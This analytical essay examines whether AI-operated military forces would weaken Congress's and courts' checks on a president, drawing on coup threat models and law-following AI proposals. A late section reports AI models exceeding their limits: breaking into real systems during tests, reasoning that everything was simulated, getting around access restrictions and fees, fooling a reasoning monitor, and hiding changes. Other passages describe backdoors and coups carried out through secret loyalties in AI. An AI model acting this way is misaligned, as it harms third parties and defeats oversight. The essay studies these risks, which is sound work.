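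The same dispute came back with the House bill for fiscal year 2027. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026) repeated the objection to advance notice about combatant commands, although the House wanted only 60 days. It also opposed a section on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, arguing that the language was imprecise and that qualities such as the degree of "human involvement" are hard to define and measure. The office did not argue there that Congress lacks the power to write such rules. In a passage about an oil pipeline that helps supply military bases, it also backed language to stop courts from issuing injunctions that impair military readiness, wording that could be read broadly to cover far more than pipelines.

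Cassidy and Swick (2026), in *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight of the Department of Defense*, read the September 2025 statement as a denial that Congress has the authority to limit the administration's power. This reading is too sweeping, because the office objected to particular sections and often said only that they "could" raise problems. They make a better practical point, that Congress cannot itself enforce a law against an executive that ignores it and so has to fall back on funding, oversight and impeachment.

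### Obedience to the president and obedience to the law

The main weakness in the case for unity is that obeying the president is different from obeying the law. The Constitution requires the president to see that the laws are faithfully executed, including laws the president dislikes. American officers swear to support and defend the Constitution, and their oath, unlike the one enlisted soldiers take, contains no promise to obey the president. A perfectly obedient force would carry out unlawful orders as well as lawful ones, including an order to prevent the next election, at which voters could otherwise punish the president.

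As Atkinson explains, Huntington's theory allows an officer to disobey an order that is militarily absurd and has no political implications. Huntington's example was Hitler deciding, late in the Second World War, whether battalions in combat should advance or retreat. Illegal and immoral orders are also familiar exceptions to the duty to obey, although scholars disagree about how wide these exceptions are. Objective control therefore depends on officers who have standards of their own. An AI force trained to match one president's wishes would have none, so control over it would be closer to the subjective control that Huntington wanted to replace. Designers could instead train military AI to hold professional standards and object to foolish orders, but the president would then face resistance from below again, and avoiding that resistance was what made AI attractive.

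Presidents also learn from subordinates who disagree with them. Goldsmith asked what would happen to the new facts that come out when departments argue over a decision. Rozenshtein answered that whether the executive branch needs such deliberation is an empirical question.

Huntington's officers stand ready to serve "any civilian group which secures legitimate authority within the state", but software trained on one president's speeches and corrections would fit that person and not the office. Somebody would have to retrain it for each new president, and if two candidates both claimed to have won, whoever held the access codes might decide the dispute.

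Hamilton considered a council of six to twelve more dangerous than one man, because so few people could easily conspire and would have more influence together than any of them had alone. He wrote that numbers give protection only when they are "so great as to render combination difficult". An army of a million people is that large, but a president, a secretary and a few commanders and engineers in charge of an AI-operated force would be about as numerous as the council he warned against.

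## The case that an AI force would free the executive from Congress and the courts

Several recent writers on AI apply Hamilton's reasoning about numbers to obedience. Congress and the courts have no troops, so a statute or a court order restrains a president mainly because the people who would have to break it may refuse, delay, resign, or tell outsiders. If software did their work, the same laws might restrain the president much less.

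Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. The paper argues that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to help, and that AI could make their help unnecessary. One of its scenarios doesn't require anyone to be planning a coup when the army buys military robots. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander in chief, and they are rushed into service out of fear of a rival power. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders.

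Forethought also describes coups by company insiders who build secret loyalties into military AI and by hackers who take control of it. Those coups could bypass the president as well as Congress. The threat to the separation of powers comes mainly from AI that is openly loyal to the president.

Rozenshtein (2025) makes a similar argument about the whole executive branch in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*. On this account, the main limits on presidents have been practical rather than constitutional, since no president can keep track of nearly three million employees. The software that Rozenshtein described to Goldsmith, trained on a president's preferences, would remove that limit.

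The two accounts differ on how capable AI must be. Forethought assumes systems that outperform top human experts and can run robots that replace soldiers, while Rozenshtein thinks the tools of 2025 were nearly enough. The argument about the military seems to require something closer to Forethought's assumption, because software in 2025 could screen officials' memos for loyalty but could not replace an infantry company.

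*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) gives three reasons why subordinates sometimes resist orders: they have legal protection if they refuse to break the law, they may be prosecuted under a later president if they do break it, and they have their own moral and political commitments. By default, AI systems would have none of these reasons to resist. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter do not oppose AI in government, and some of them want a great deal of it.

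The change could also happen without anyone deciding on it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes military leaders concluding that faster and possibly cheaper AI systems should replace people, until human oversight becomes impractical. Today, a government that mistreats its soldiers or their hometowns badly enough risks that the soldiers will turn on it or stand aside while others do. That risk restrains the government, and each soldier it replaces with AI weakens this restraint a little, even if every purchase makes sense to the person who approves it.

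### A deployment that Congress and a court have forbidden

Suppose a president sends 2,000 soldiers into a large city to deal with protests and keeps them there after the protests end. Congress forbids any spending on the deployment, overriding the president's veto. A federal judge rules it unlawful and orders the troops out within ten days. The president replies that both decisions intrude on the commander in chief's powers and tells the secretary of defense to keep the soldiers where they are.

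A federal official now has to certify payments for the soldiers' food, fuel and lodging, and can be personally liable for unlawful ones. Knowingly spending money that Congress has withheld can also be a crime under the Antideficiency Act, although prosecutors have apparently never charged anyone with it. A paymaster might refuse to pay, ask for a written legal opinion, or delay payment for a month.

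Military lawyers (judge advocates) advise commanders on whether an order is lawful. They cannot cancel the order, but their written warning makes it harder for a general to plead ignorance later. The general then has to pass the order down through several levels of command, and officers at any level can ask for clarification, delay or retire.

The president needs soldiers to keep staffing the checkpoints. They may do it halfheartedly, and if a crowd arrives they have to decide how hard to push back. The president also needs caterers, bus companies and fuel suppliers. Soldiers worked without pay for months in 1877, but a catering company probably would not.

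None of these people could end the deployment alone. But the president has to keep most of them cooperating for weeks, while judges, members of Congress and reporters ask them what they are doing.

### The same deployment with machines

Now replace the soldiers with 2,000 ground robots and drones that patrol the same streets, which no military could manage today.

The machines need no food or lodging, and software could check the remaining invoices against a set of rules. If the administration changed the rules to treat the funding ban as unconstitutional, the payments would go through without a paymaster looking at each one. Legal review could also be automated, and a system that applied the executive branch's own legal opinions would always reach the same conclusions as the president's lawyers.

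Fewer officers would have to pass on the order. Rozenshtein cites Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to analyze video, in which 20 people now do work that used to take 2,000. If the same ratio held in the city, the president would need 20 people instead of the 2,000 soldiers.

The robots at the checkpoints would not hesitate in front of a crowd unless their designers had built them to refuse unlawful orders. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggests that a president with such a force would probably not have it shoot protesters, because the robots could just make them go home. He thinks current law might even allow the military to program robots to obey only the commander in chief. That would go against the spirit of the Constitution, but the framers did not write it with a robot army in mind.

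Suppliers would keep the most power, since they could stop providing spare parts, computing and software updates. That power would depend on how easily the government could switch suppliers. The Pentagon kept adopting AI after it dropped Anthropic. A company that has released a model openly may not be able to withhold it at all. Rozenshtein makes this point about Meta's Llama, which the Trump administration used to sort federal employees' replies to a mass email.

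The few people still involved would each have more power than a soldier has now. An engineer with the right access might be able to disable the whole fleet. But a president could pick 20 people for their loyalty much more easily than 2,000.

### Whistleblowers

Refusing orders usually works only if many people do it, but one person can expose a secret. O'Keefe and colleagues list scandals that government insiders exposed, including the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. They expect AI systems to keep quiet by default, because the government will have them built to protect its secrets. Officials might then give AI their most controversial work.

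The fewer people an operation involves, the less likely it is to leak. Suppose each person has one chance in 200 of telling a reporter, whatever the others do. A leak is almost certain with 2,000 people, but the chance is just under 10 percent with 20. The real chance with 20 is probably lower, because the president would have chosen them with leaks in mind.

Whistleblowing is a slow check. American soldiers killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in March 1968, and the public did not learn of it until November 1969. A leak would also add little to what people already knew about the city, since anyone could see the robots in the street. It would be more useful for exposing what they could not see, such as which account funded the deployment, or an order to prepare for mass arrests.

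### How much human refusal is worth

This argument may overstate how much human soldiers restrain the executive. Military law presumes that orders are lawful, and a soldier who disobeys one risks a court-martial, where a military judge decides whether the order was lawful. VanLandingham (2026), in *The Burden That Should Not Be Theirs*, explains that the duty to disobey covers only "patently" unlawful orders. In practice these are orders to commit a crime, such as killing a sleeping detainee or shooting a peaceful protester. A soldier who obeys any other unlawful order faces no penalty.

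VanLandingham, a law professor and former Air Force lawyer, is writing about wars that Congress has not approved, and the record of military resistance to such wars is discouraging. In 2016 an Army captain argued in federal court that Congress had not properly authorized the campaign against the Islamic State. The court answered that doubts about congressional authorization give a soldier "no right, let alone a duty, to disobey military orders". In January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president in an operation that Congress had not authorized, and the US military did not resist carrying it out.

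By this standard, the soldiers in the city would have little reason to refuse. An order to keep guarding a street corner is not an order to commit a crime. An order to make arrests might be, because violating the Posse Comitatus Act is a crime, but the president could invoke the Insurrection Act, which lets troops enforce the law in some emergencies. Ghiotto, in *(Un)lawful Orders*, argues that such a legal justification gives an order a "gloss of lawfulness" that officers will struggle to see through. They are not trained to settle constitutional questions, and they face serious consequences if they refuse and turn out to be wrong. Ghiotto applies this argument even to an order to assassinate the president's political rival, and concludes that the military might carry out a presidential coup instead of stopping it.

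In *Reforming Military Obedience*, Nohle cites research showing that ordinary people tend to obey even when they have no legal duty to. Punishing disobedience adds to this tendency and, Nohle argues, in effect extends the president's power beyond its legal limits. Nohle would give soldiers a legal right to refuse orders that break the constitutional or international limits on war. This would strengthen the human check on the president, but it would do little in a force with hardly any soldiers.

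VanLandingham puts more hope in senior officers, who understand the legal issues better and can protest early or retire. Admiral Alvin Holsey's retirement in the fall of 2025 was reportedly linked to concerns about the legality of US strikes on boats in the Caribbean. But the strikes were still going on when Nohle wrote in early 2026. VanLandingham concludes that Congress should stop relying on the military to prevent illegal wars and use its control of funding instead.

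The other main objection is that an AI-operated force would still need technicians, power plants and factories, so the president would still depend on people, though different ones. Forethought replies that AI could eventually do this physical work too, and could even build up a force without human workers who might reveal it. That is much more speculative than replacing some soldiers. Until it happened, a strike by maintenance crews could ground much of the fleet, though probably not in the first few days, when a coup usually succeeds or fails.

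### Seoul, December 2024

Leaders who use troops against their own institutions sometimes fail because the troops don't do what the plan requires. This is the best answer to the claim that soldiers nearly always obey, and South Korea is a recent and well-documented case.

At 10:29 p.m. on December 3, 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law after months of conflict with an opposition-controlled legislature. Hundreds of troops, including special forces, went to the National Assembly, while police blocked the entrance and some lawmakers climbed the walls to get in, according to The Korea Times (2025). Newsday reported that senior officers later said Yoon had ordered them to drag lawmakers out before they could vote to end martial law. Yoon said the troops were there to keep order.

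The lawmakers voted anyway, within two and a half hours of the declaration. The vote was 190 to none (Delury 2025, *Separation of Powers Defeats Imperial Presidency in South Korea*), and Yoon's government lifted martial law at about 4:30 a.m. The Constitutional Court later removed Yoon from office. It rejected his defense that martial law had been only a warning and found that he had tried to overcome the legislature by military force (Hong, *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*).

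Kwak (2025), in *South Korea's Impeachment Tests*, counts the troops' "hesitant, lukewarm response" among the reasons that martial law failed, along with the citizens who rushed to the building, the lawmakers who got inside, and the members of Yoon's own party who voted with the opposition. It is hard to say how much the hesitation mattered compared with the other reasons. The trial court also found efforts to limit live ammunition and direct force, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*, so some of the restraint may have come from the planners. Still, special forces determined to clear the chamber could probably have got past an unarmed crowd in two and a half hours.

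The senior commanders did much less to stop Yoon. In September 2026 a Seoul court sentenced five of them to between nine and 18 years in prison for sending the troops and organizing teams to arrest politicians, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). This counts against VanLandingham's hope that resistance will come from the top. The generals passed the orders down. The hesitation came from soldiers who were face to face with the people they were supposed to move, and an AI-operated force would remove those soldiers first.

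Future Korean generals will know about these sentences and about the life sentence Yoon received for rebellion, which he has appealed (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). The threat of prison can't deter software, although it can deter the people who give it orders.

An earlier Korean case suggests that the legal rule could not have worked without people willing to act on it. In 1952 the Assembly also voted to lift martial law, but the president ignored the vote. According to I-CONnect, a blog on constitutional law, 2024 was different because of how people responded to the vote.

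A single refusal is often not enough to stop an operation. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Group Army against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities jailed Xu, and the army went in under other officers.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh's theory of coups helps explain both outcomes. As Davidson summarizes it for AXRP, soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize radio stations to convince every unit that the others have already joined. If Singh is right, units' choices matter a great deal, but they depend less on conscience than on what each unit expects the others to do. A visible delay, like the one in Seoul, can persuade everyone else that the coup is failing.

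This also means plotters need only a small part of the military. Davidson thinks 10 percent of an automated force could be enough if it was loyal to them and the other 90 percent did nothing. If so, the danger would begin well before AI operated most of the force, and programming the remaining machines to stand still in a constitutional crisis would help the plotters.

Counting refusals probably understates the value of this check, because leaders may avoid giving orders they expect soldiers to resist. In June 2020 President Trump threatened to send active-duty troops against protesters. Defense Secretary Mark Esper publicly opposed using the Insurrection Act, and Trump did not invoke it, though he might have held back even without Esper's opposition.

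Human soldiers would therefore be a weak check on the president for most of the city deployment, when all they had to do was stay at their posts. They would be a stronger check if thousands of residents marched on a checkpoint after the court's deadline had passed. The president could count on robots that were sure to obey, but would have to guess whether soldiers would use force, and might withdraw them rather than find out.

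## The case that military AI can be built to obey the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents to work loyally for whoever commands them but refuse to do anything illegal. By agents they mean AI systems that can do any task on a computer as well as a human expert. This design is an alternative to robots that always obey the president. They think the case for it is strongest in government, where they want the law to require it.

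The alternative is what they call an AI henchman, which obeys the law only when breaking it would do its principal more harm than good, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. In one of their scenarios, set in 2032, a president in a tight reelection race secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill the rival candidate. The agents look up the candidate's travel plans, hack the campaign's self-driving bus and steer it off a bridge. A soldier would have a duty to refuse that order, and law-following agents would be designed to refuse it too.

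Military AI systems might also refuse unlawful orders in cases where soldiers usually don't. *Congress Must Define 'Unlawful Order' Under Military Law* (Maurer, 2026) suggests that people rarely question an order when it looks routine and comes from someone far above them whom they trust to have asked a lawyer. Maurer, a former military lawyer, bases this on experience, since nobody has studied the question directly. Software need not defer to rank. It could check an order against statutes and recent rulings in seconds, and it would not risk a court-martial by refusing.

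In the city deployment that Congress and a judge had forbidden, human soldiers would probably have stayed at their posts, while law-following robots would leave when the judge's ten-day deadline passed. Statutes and court orders would then restrain the president more than they do now, so AI would strengthen the separation of powers, contrary to the worry that it would weaken it. O'Keefe and colleagues, in their work on AI in the executive branch, ask whether such systems could comply automatically with court orders and even congressional subpoenas.

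### What the design requires

The law would have to place duties on the software itself. At present it regulates governments and companies through the people who act for them. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's article proposes treating AI agents as "legal actors", which have duties but not necessarily rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, looks to Spanish law for an existing model of an entity that is not a full legal person. Such duties would give testers a standard and let Congress demand compliance before the military could use a system, even though the threat of punishment would not deter a drone.

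The agent also has to judge legality on the spot. Older proposals had programmers translate a few rules into code, but current models can read statutes and cases as they are written. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 got at most a B on law school exams in 2022, while the company's o3 model got several A+ grades in 2025. Models have improved a good deal since. But law exams supply the facts, which a drone has to work out from sensor data. Some of the law of war also has no formula. The rule of proportionality, for example, requires weighing expected harm to civilians against military advantage.

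The designers also need a rule for unclear cases. Soldiers are expected to presume that an order is lawful. An agent could do the same, refuse whenever it had serious doubts, or stop and ask a human lawyer. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's article suggests consulting lawyers in hard cases but not every time, because that would make the agents too slow. It also says that an agent should sometimes be able to take a legal risk. The right rule probably depends on the action, since a robot can wait an hour for advice before arresting a protester with little harm, but a ship may be lost if its air defense system waits a minute.

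The hardest requirement may be to stop anyone from later removing the constraint that makes the AI obey the law. O'Keefe and colleagues would require agents to pass a test of their obedience to law before the government could deploy them. They also suggest chips that run only certified agents, and say Congress could require the government to use only those chips. But the law changes, so someone has to keep updating the system, and whoever can update it to follow a new statute can probably also update it to ignore an old one. A software update could make the system ignore Congress overnight, while retraining a million soldiers to do so would take years and people would notice. A developer could also hide a backdoor that makes the system break the law when it receives a certain signal, and ordinary testing might not find it.

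### Whose reading of the law?

A system that passed all of these tests would still need a rule for whose interpretation of the law to follow. The US strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs show why this matters. Maurer counts at least 35 in 2025 and reports that most expert commentators thought them illegal, for reasons that include the limits of the president's constitutional power and the federal murder statutes. One dispute is about timing. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally requires the president to end US involvement in "hostilities" within 60 days of reporting it to Congress, unless Congress authorizes it. The president reported the first strike in early September, and Congress did not authorize the campaign. Suppose that in mid-November, after the 60 days had run out, a commander ordered an AI-operated drone to sink another boat.

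If the drone followed the executive branch's lawyers, it would fire. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issues legal opinions that bind the executive branch. Its head reportedly told members of Congress that the strikes were not "hostilities", because the boats could not endanger American forces. On that reading, a force with no people in danger might never start the 60-day clock, so an AI-operated force could fight for years without a vote in Congress.

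One reason to follow the office is that it can give a single answer in advance and deals with many questions that never reach a court. Another is that the president has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a statute that made AI agents reject the president's interpretation would intrude on that authority. But the office works for the president, who can overrule it. In 2011 President Obama reportedly rejected its view that the air campaign in Libya counted as hostilities and sided with other government lawyers. A drone that follows executive lawyers therefore ends up following the president, which the design was supposed to prevent.

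If the drone followed the text Congress enacted, it would probably hold its fire. The resolution does not define "hostilities", but firing missiles at boats fits the ordinary meaning, and the House committee that drafted the law chose the word because it was broader than "armed conflict". But the drone would be settling a question that lawyers have argued over for fifty years. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an agent reasoning for itself from legal texts could reach "radically unorthodox legal conclusions" and destabilize the legal order by acting on them. The workshop proceedings raise the related question of whether such an agent should follow the ordinary meaning of a law's words or its purpose. Engineers would decide many cases in advance by choosing between these methods.

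No court had ruled on the strikes, so a drone built to follow the latest court ruling would have no ruling to apply. In 2016, the judge dismissed the Army captain's challenge to the war on the Islamic State without deciding whether the war was legal. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having agents predict how a court would rule, as federal judges sometimes predict how a state's highest court would read state law. The agent would have to ignore improper considerations, such as the chance of bribing the judge or getting a pardon. But in a dispute over war powers, the most accurate prediction is often that the court would dismiss the case, which leaves open whether the drone may fire.

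Court rulings work much better where they exist, as in the city deployment. Even then, a single district judge might be able to impose a personal theory of the law on every AI agent in the government at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such disputes to a panel of district judges drawn at random from around the country. Appeals would also cause trouble, because if a higher court suspended the order a day later, the robots would return to the city they had just left.

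A sensible compromise would be for the system to obey any court order in force, refuse whatever a statute plainly forbids, and otherwise accept the executive's reading of the law. The robots would then leave the city, but the drone would probably still sink the boat, because the meaning of "hostilities" is arguable. Law-following AI would therefore strengthen Congress and the courts most where a statute or court order is already clear, and much less in wars that Congress has neither approved nor plainly forbidden.

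### How well current models respect limits

Developers already tell their models to obey the law. O'Keefe and colleagues note that OpenAI's published rules for its models include one to "comply with applicable laws". The best recent evidence on whether models reliably stay within limits comes from Anthropic's investigations of its own Claude models.

In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

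Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that none of this was real, despite strong evidence that it was. When researchers reran the model from points partway through the incident and made the evidence clearer, it became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

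The other models did somewhat better. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company it knew was real, assuming the company was part of the exercise, but it went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. An early version of Opus 4.6 had no way to abort its task and broke into outside systems, which suggests that a military system would need both the willingness to refuse and a practical way to do it. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behavior, but expects such actions to be unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack.

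The October report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes less serious behavior that may be more relevant to the separation of powers. Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), in another case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to remember seeing someone who matched a description. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

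In most of these cases the models seem to have been trying to finish a task rather than escape human control, but that could still be a problem for Congress. A logistics agent ordered to keep a deployment supplied might treat a funding ban much as Claude treated the fee, as an obstacle to work around. The simulation incidents also suggest that an official might get a law-following system to break the law without altering it, just by telling it falsely that an appeals court had lifted the injunction or that the whole operation was an exercise.

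Anthropic no longer relies only on the models' own restraint. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a separate program the company has added, which blocks an attempt to escape a test environment before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Military AI could have a similar program, but that program would also need protection from the executive. Monitors can also fail. One that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

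None of this shows how a model built for the military would behave. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution, a document it uses to train Claude, which tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. The document covers the company's general-access models. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri 2026) points out that Anthropic told *Time* that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution".

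Abiri, a law professor, adds that contracts set the limits on military use. When the Pentagon demanded the use of Claude for "all lawful purposes" in February 2026, Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The phrase "all lawful purposes" leaves open who decides what is lawful, though it sounds like a commitment to law-following AI. In practice, the executive's own lawyers would usually decide. Abiri wants public institutions to decide instead of those lawyers or the company.

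### A force that can refuse its commanders

A system that can refuse illegal orders can also refuse legal ones by mistake. The workshop proceedings warn that an autonomous weapon might wrongly decline to attack a lawful target and leave allied soldiers exposed. Even a low error rate could matter, because a force that made 100,000 decisions a day and wrongly refused one in a thousand would fail to carry out 100 lawful orders a day. An enemy could try to raise that number by parking missile launchers beside something that looked like a hospital, or by feeding the system a forged court order.

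Copies of the same software would tend to make the same legal mistake at the same moment, whereas soldiers' mistakes vary from one person to the next. One bad inference about a treaty could therefore ground a whole fleet in the first hour of a war. Whoever controlled the system's legal interpretation could also disarm the country without using force.

A more basic worry is that a model might cite the law to refuse orders it objects to for other reasons. Anthropic has published case studies in which models pursued aims of their own against a user's instructions, including by altering records and hiding a code change. A capable model with such aims could find a legal argument for refusing almost any order, and Mythos 5 showed how readily a model can reason its way to a convenient conclusion. Commanders would struggle to tell whether a legal objection was sincere.

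Supporters can answer that the army already consists of people who may refuse illegal orders, and few civilians regard that as a threat. Refusing is also much less dangerous than acting. A force that could decline an order, but could never choose its own targets or arrest the president for breaking the law, could not seize power by itself. But as Davidson's point about coups implies, machines that could only refuse would not stop a small disloyal part of the force unless someone with lawful authority ordered them to intervene.

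## Does divided authority make an army less responsive? The American and British records

A force that always obeyed the law could still be hard to direct, because the law leaves open most of what an army does, and the president and Congress may want different things from it. Deborah Avant studied what armies do with that freedom, and her findings support Huntington's case against divided authority. She set out her theory in a 1993 article and developed it in *Political Institutions and Military Change* (Avant, 1994), which compares the British army in the Boer War and Malaya with the US Army in Vietnam. Her explanation depends much more than Huntington's on who decides which officers advance.

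### How Avant's theory works

Avant assumes that people at every level try to increase their political power. Politicians want to win elections, and officers want rank, funding for their branch and freedom to run it. Military leaders will therefore pursue civilian goals when they expect to be rewarded for it.

Under a unified government they usually can expect one. If a British cabinet dislikes the way a general is fighting, it can appoint someone else, and the general has no second authority to appeal to. Avant's later restatement of the theory, an essay in Vincent Davis's collection *Civil-Military Relations and the Not-Quite Wars of the Present and Future* (1996), describes this as checking the military after the fact. The cabinet doesn't need to write detailed rules in advance. Officers who have seen a colleague lose a command will try to work out what the cabinet wants, and those who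 are good at it will tend to be promoted.

Divided civilians find this harder for two reasons. One is that the president and Congress answer to different voters and so disagree about policy. The military tends to side with whichever is closer to its own view. After the Civil War, for example, army leaders sided with Congress because both wanted a more active policy toward the defeated South than the president did.

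The other reason, which Avant's essay treats as more common, is that the two branches distrust each other's methods of oversight even when they agree on the goal. Many members of Congress accepted President Kennedy's aim of preparing for small wars as well as nuclear ones, but they disliked how Defense Secretary Robert McNamara supervised the services. That disagreement gave the Army more room to decide what preparing for small wars meant.

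A secretary who can promote officers for carrying out the president's strategy can also promote them for telling Congress what the president wants it to hear. Congress therefore has reason to resist giving the secretary that power, and the president has reason to resist giving it to Congress. The branches can agree on budgets, reports and procedures, and they leave the judgment of officers largely to other officers. A major who wants to become a colonel then has to impress colonels and generals, who reached their own rank by mastering the kind of war the army prefers. This can frustrate a president even if nobody disobeys an order, because the army keeps promoting people who think it is already doing the right thing.

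Avant expects disagreement among civilians to make policy slower, more expensive and more cautious, and to give military opinion more weight. In the 1990s, civilians wanted plans for dangerous places that would risk no casualties and cost little. Often no plan could meet all these demands, and any plan that failed to meet one would anger somebody in Congress or the administration, so officers hedged.

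Avant still does not reject divided control. A military that answers to one authority responds faster, but it also carries out that authority's mistakes faster. Vietnam had shown the harm in starting a war that the country would not support to the end, and Avant thought that reluctant military advice might be useful until the president and Congress agreed on their goals.

### The British army in South Africa and Malaya

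The Boer War began in October 1899, when two Boer republics in southern Africa attacked after years of British political pressure and military threats. The British cabinet wanted the army to defeat them and bring them into the empire. In one week that December the army lost three battles, mostly to farmers firing modern rifles from cover. Within days the cabinet sent out a new commander, Lord Roberts. The troops learned to spread out, use the ground and fight on horseback, and by the middle of 1900 they had taken both capitals.

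The Boers then turned to guerrilla war, and the army changed its methods again. It divided the country with barbed wire and about 8,000 small forts and swept one section at a time. It also burned farms and put Boer and African civilians in camps, where more than 40,000 people died, most of them children. The army was responsive in that the government got the victory it wanted, but its methods appalled many people in Britain. After an outcry, civilian officials took over the camps and the death rate fell.

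In Malaya, a British colony, communist guerrillas began killing planters and officials in 1948. The army first sent large columns through the jungle but found few guerrillas. Civilian leaders wanted soldiers to support the police and the administration instead, and to cut the guerrillas off from the villagers who fed them. From 1950 the authorities moved about half a million people, most of them ethnic Chinese, into guarded villages. Committees of officials, police and soldiers ran operations, and the army came to rely more on small patrols. In 1952 the cabinet put General Gerald Templer in charge of both the civil government and the troops.

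Avant attributes the relative ease of both changes to Britain's political structure. But the army in Malaya still needed about two years to abandon its first approach, and much of the learning in South Africa probably came from below. According to War on the Rocks, the British army discovered the value of giving veterans somewhere to share what they had learned. Officers who argue about tactics in this way may improve them without pressure from a cabinet.

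### The US Army, the Marines and the CIA in Vietnam

In 1962 Kennedy called for "a wholly different kind of force" to fight guerrillas, in a speech quoted in *Missed Opportunities*, an article on Kennedy and the Marine Corps. The Army added training courses, wrote manuals and enlarged its Special Forces, but did not reorganize around this kind of war. Its chief of staff, General George Decker, told Kennedy that any good soldier could handle guerrillas. Kennedy replaced Decker within the year, but the new chief, Earle Wheeler, soon said publicly that the problem in Vietnam was essentially military.

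As Wheeler's appointment illustrates, a president can dismiss a general, but the candidates to replace him have all come up through the same system. In the 1960s officers usually became generals by commanding conventional units, and years spent advising villagers did little for their chances. When American combat units arrived in 1965, the Army mostly fought with large formations, helicopters and artillery. In a review of Avant's book, Kimberly Marten Zisk (1995) summarizes the argument that the Army was committed to ideas suited to Europe and could "dance around presidential attempts" to change them.

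Avant compares the Army with two other American organizations in Vietnam, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Marine Corps. In late 1961 the CIA began arming people in the central highlands to defend their own villages, and Army Special Forces trained them under the agency's direction. The program reached some 200 villages within about a year. The Army took it over in 1963 and used more of the villagers for attacks and border patrols. The contrast fits the theory, because Congress supervised the CIA very lightly at the time and the agency answered almost only to the president.

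The Marines placed squads of about 14 men in villages, where they lived and patrolled with a platoon of local militia. This was much closer to what Kennedy had asked for than Army practice was, although the program never included more than a few percent of the Marines in Vietnam. The program fits the theory less easily. Like the Army, the Marines answered to both the president and Congress, but they had unusually strong support in Congress. *Congress and the Marine Corps* (Packard 2017) describes a close working relationship that the corps has cultivated for 75 years. Under the theory, that support should have made the Marines freer than anyone to ignore the president.

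The Marines may have ignored the president and happened to prefer something similar to what he wanted. They had fought small wars in the Caribbean and Central America before the Second World War and had written a manual about them. *Missed Opportunities* also quotes a judgment that, on counterinsurgency (defeating guerrillas), the Marines were the "most obtuse of all" the services and expected the subject to go away. If they did ignore the president, their conduct in the villages is poor evidence of responsiveness, because they were not acting on his wishes.

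### Other reasons armies adapt or don't

The main rival explanation is organizational culture. Long (2010), in *First War Syndrome*, argues that an army forms its beliefs about war from the experiences that first made it a profession, then teaches them in its staff college for generations. The formative experience for the US Army was the Civil War, a contest of huge armies. For the Marines it was small interventions abroad, and for the British army it was the Crimean War and policing an empire.

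Long tests Avant's explanation against this one. If political institutions mattered most, civilian pressure should have changed the British army but not the American services, and there should be signs of officers using Congress to resist it. Long finds instead that the US Army and the Marines fought very differently under the same president and Congress, and that the Marines fought much like the British in Kenya in the 1950s, even though Britain had a different constitution. Civilian pressure had little effect on the US Army.

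Long's clearest evidence comes from a single South Vietnamese province where the Marines operated in 1966 and 1967, followed by the Army into 1968. The terrain, local government and enemy were much the same, but the Marines generally used small units and limited firepower, while the Army used large units and heavy firepower. The comparison is good but imperfect because the enemy launched its largest offensive of the war to that point in early 1968, after the Army took over. Long also finds that culture matters less when the situation is clear. The two services fought alike against large, heavily armed North Vietnamese units near the border.

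In Iraq after 2003, the British and the Marines again favored small units and local partners. This approach eventually worked for the Marines in Anbar province but failed for the British in Basra, where they could not find allies. Adapting therefore does not guarantee that an army will win.

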